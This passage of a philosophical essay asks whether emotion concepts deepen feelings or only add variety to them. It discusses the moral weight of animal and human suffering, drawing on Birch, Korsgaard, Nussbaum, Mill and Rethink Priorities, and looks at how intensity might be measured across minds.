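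The longer-term findings are more encouraging. In another study that Lo and colleagues cite, people who paid attention to their emotions felt worse at the time but tended to feel better later. Adolescents who distinguish their emotions finely also seem less likely to become depressed under stress.

Someone who works out that she is ashamed, and not just upset, may find the shame painful and then deal with what caused it. The concept would then have made her feeling more intense at first but shorter overall. Whether that counts as deepening depends on which aspect of depth one means, such as intensity or duration. These studies show what happens when people deliberately use emotion concepts they already have. They can't show how strong her feeling would have been if she had never had the concept of shame.

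People who reason well may also cope better. Rethink Priorities mentions a study in which more intelligent children were less likely to have widespread chronic pain in middle age. Differences in body weight and social class explained part of the link, and Rethink Priorities warns against reading much into the finding.

### What variety is worth without intensity

If concepts add kinds of feeling but don't make any feeling stronger or longer, it is unclear why the extra kinds should matter morally.

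Birch argues that any experience that feels good or bad is enough to give a creature interests that matter, whether or not it has emotion concepts. He reaches this conclusion from three different ethical theories. For a classical utilitarian, suffering counts whether or not a concept shapes it. Christine Korsgaard thinks we should respect animals as ends in themselves and treat what they value as valuable, and she thinks they value things through feeling good or bad. In her recent work on justice, Nussbaum holds that people can wrong any creature that strives toward what feels good and away from what feels bad. A gardener who thwarts a plant doesn't wrong it, because the plant feels nothing.

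None of these theories gives a feeling extra weight because an emotion concept applies to it. If a hen's distress and a man's embarrassment are equally intense and equally long, a classical utilitarian has no reason to relieve the embarrassment first.

Variety could still matter indirectly on Korsgaard's and Nussbaum's views. A creature that can be proud, hopeful and ashamed probably values more things than one that can't, so there are more ways to thwart it. A prisoner with enough food and a warm bed may be miserable because he is missing his daughter's wedding. His interest in being there is one that a hen doesn't have. This gives him more interests than the hen, but it doesn't make his interest in avoiding pain any weightier than hers.

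John Stuart Mill is the best-known defender of the view that some pleasures are better than others even when they are no more intense. He thought pleasures of the intellect, the feelings and the imagination were higher in quality than merely bodily ones. His test was to ask people who had experienced both, and he thought they would not give up the higher pleasures for any amount of the lower. If he was right, a mind that acquired the concept of friendship might gain something that no amount of good food could replace.

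Mill's test works reasonably well when someone has experienced both pleasures. A woman who enjoys both puddings and poetry can say which she would miss more. The test works badly for comparing human pleasures with those of a mind that lacks the concepts, because no human has experienced the latter. Just as people struggle to imagine feeling bad without applying a concept, they are likely to misjudge a dog's pleasure in a smell when they imagine it. A person may prefer poetry to what she imagines a dog feels, but her preference is little evidence of what the dog would lose.

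If friendship is better than an equally intense bodily pleasure, as a preference for higher pleasures implies, then betrayal may be worse than an equally intense bodily pain. It isn't obvious that a mind that became capable of both would be better off, since it would have more to lose as well as more to gain. Someone might reply that a varied life is worth having even if it contains no more happiness. That is a respectable view, but the reason for holding it would be the value of variety itself, not the supposed depth of the feelings.

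### What a measure of intensity would have to do

Researchers would need to compare intensity across minds to learn whether concepts widen its range, and choices alone can't provide this comparison. Suppose a rat will accept a pain of −10 to get food worth +12, and another animal, whose feelings are all ten times as strong, will accept −100 to get food worth +120. Both make the same choice because the food outweighs the pain. An observer could use such choices to rank the feelings within each animal, but not to compare one animal's scale with the other's.

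One response is that the question has no answer, because the intensity of a feeling is just the strength of a creature's own preferences. Rethink Priorities rejects this because it gets the explanation backwards. People prefer a stubbed toe to a broken leg because the toe hurts less, and it would be odd to say that the toe hurts less because they prefer it.

Another response is that absolute intensity affects motivation. Rethink Priorities argues that evolution is unlikely to have produced animals whose feelings are all extremely faint or all extremely strong, because faint feelings would hardly move them to act and agony would be too distracting. This may rule out the most extreme possibilities, but a faint feeling might be motivating enough in a mind where all the others are fainter.

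Behaviour is an uncertain guide even to bodily pain. Prey animals that show little pain may be hiding their injuries from predators, or they may have evolved to feel less pain. To find out which, Rethink Priorities suggests scanning the brains of a sheep and a wolf during the same painful procedure. If the wolf howled and the sheep stayed silent, but their brains responded alike, the sheep would probably be hiding its pain.

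Human reports have problems too. Dolan notes that someone who has been through extreme pain may afterwards call a pain "moderate" that she would once have called severe. Similarly, someone whose concepts had made her capable of terrible grief might rate her headaches lower than before, and her ratings would then hide the change researchers were looking for.

The most promising physical marker so far is gamma oscillations, a fast rhythm of electrical activity in the brain. Their strength varies with how much pain people report and also seems to track pain in mice and rats. But the same reading might correspond to different amounts of pain in a mouse and a person, and the marker might not detect grief at all. To test the two routes, researchers would need a marker that measured both bodily and emotional suffering on one scale and didn't depend on self-reports.

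Researchers could use such a marker to study people first, without causing any suffering. Some hospital patients are already in pain when they receive bad news that only a mind with certain concepts could understand, such as a diagnosis that rules out having children. If the marker's reading rose after the news even in patients whose pain was already extreme, the emotion would be adding to the pain, and concepts would probably make the worst that a mind can feel even worse. If it rose only in patients whose pain was mild, extreme pain would be displacing the emotion.
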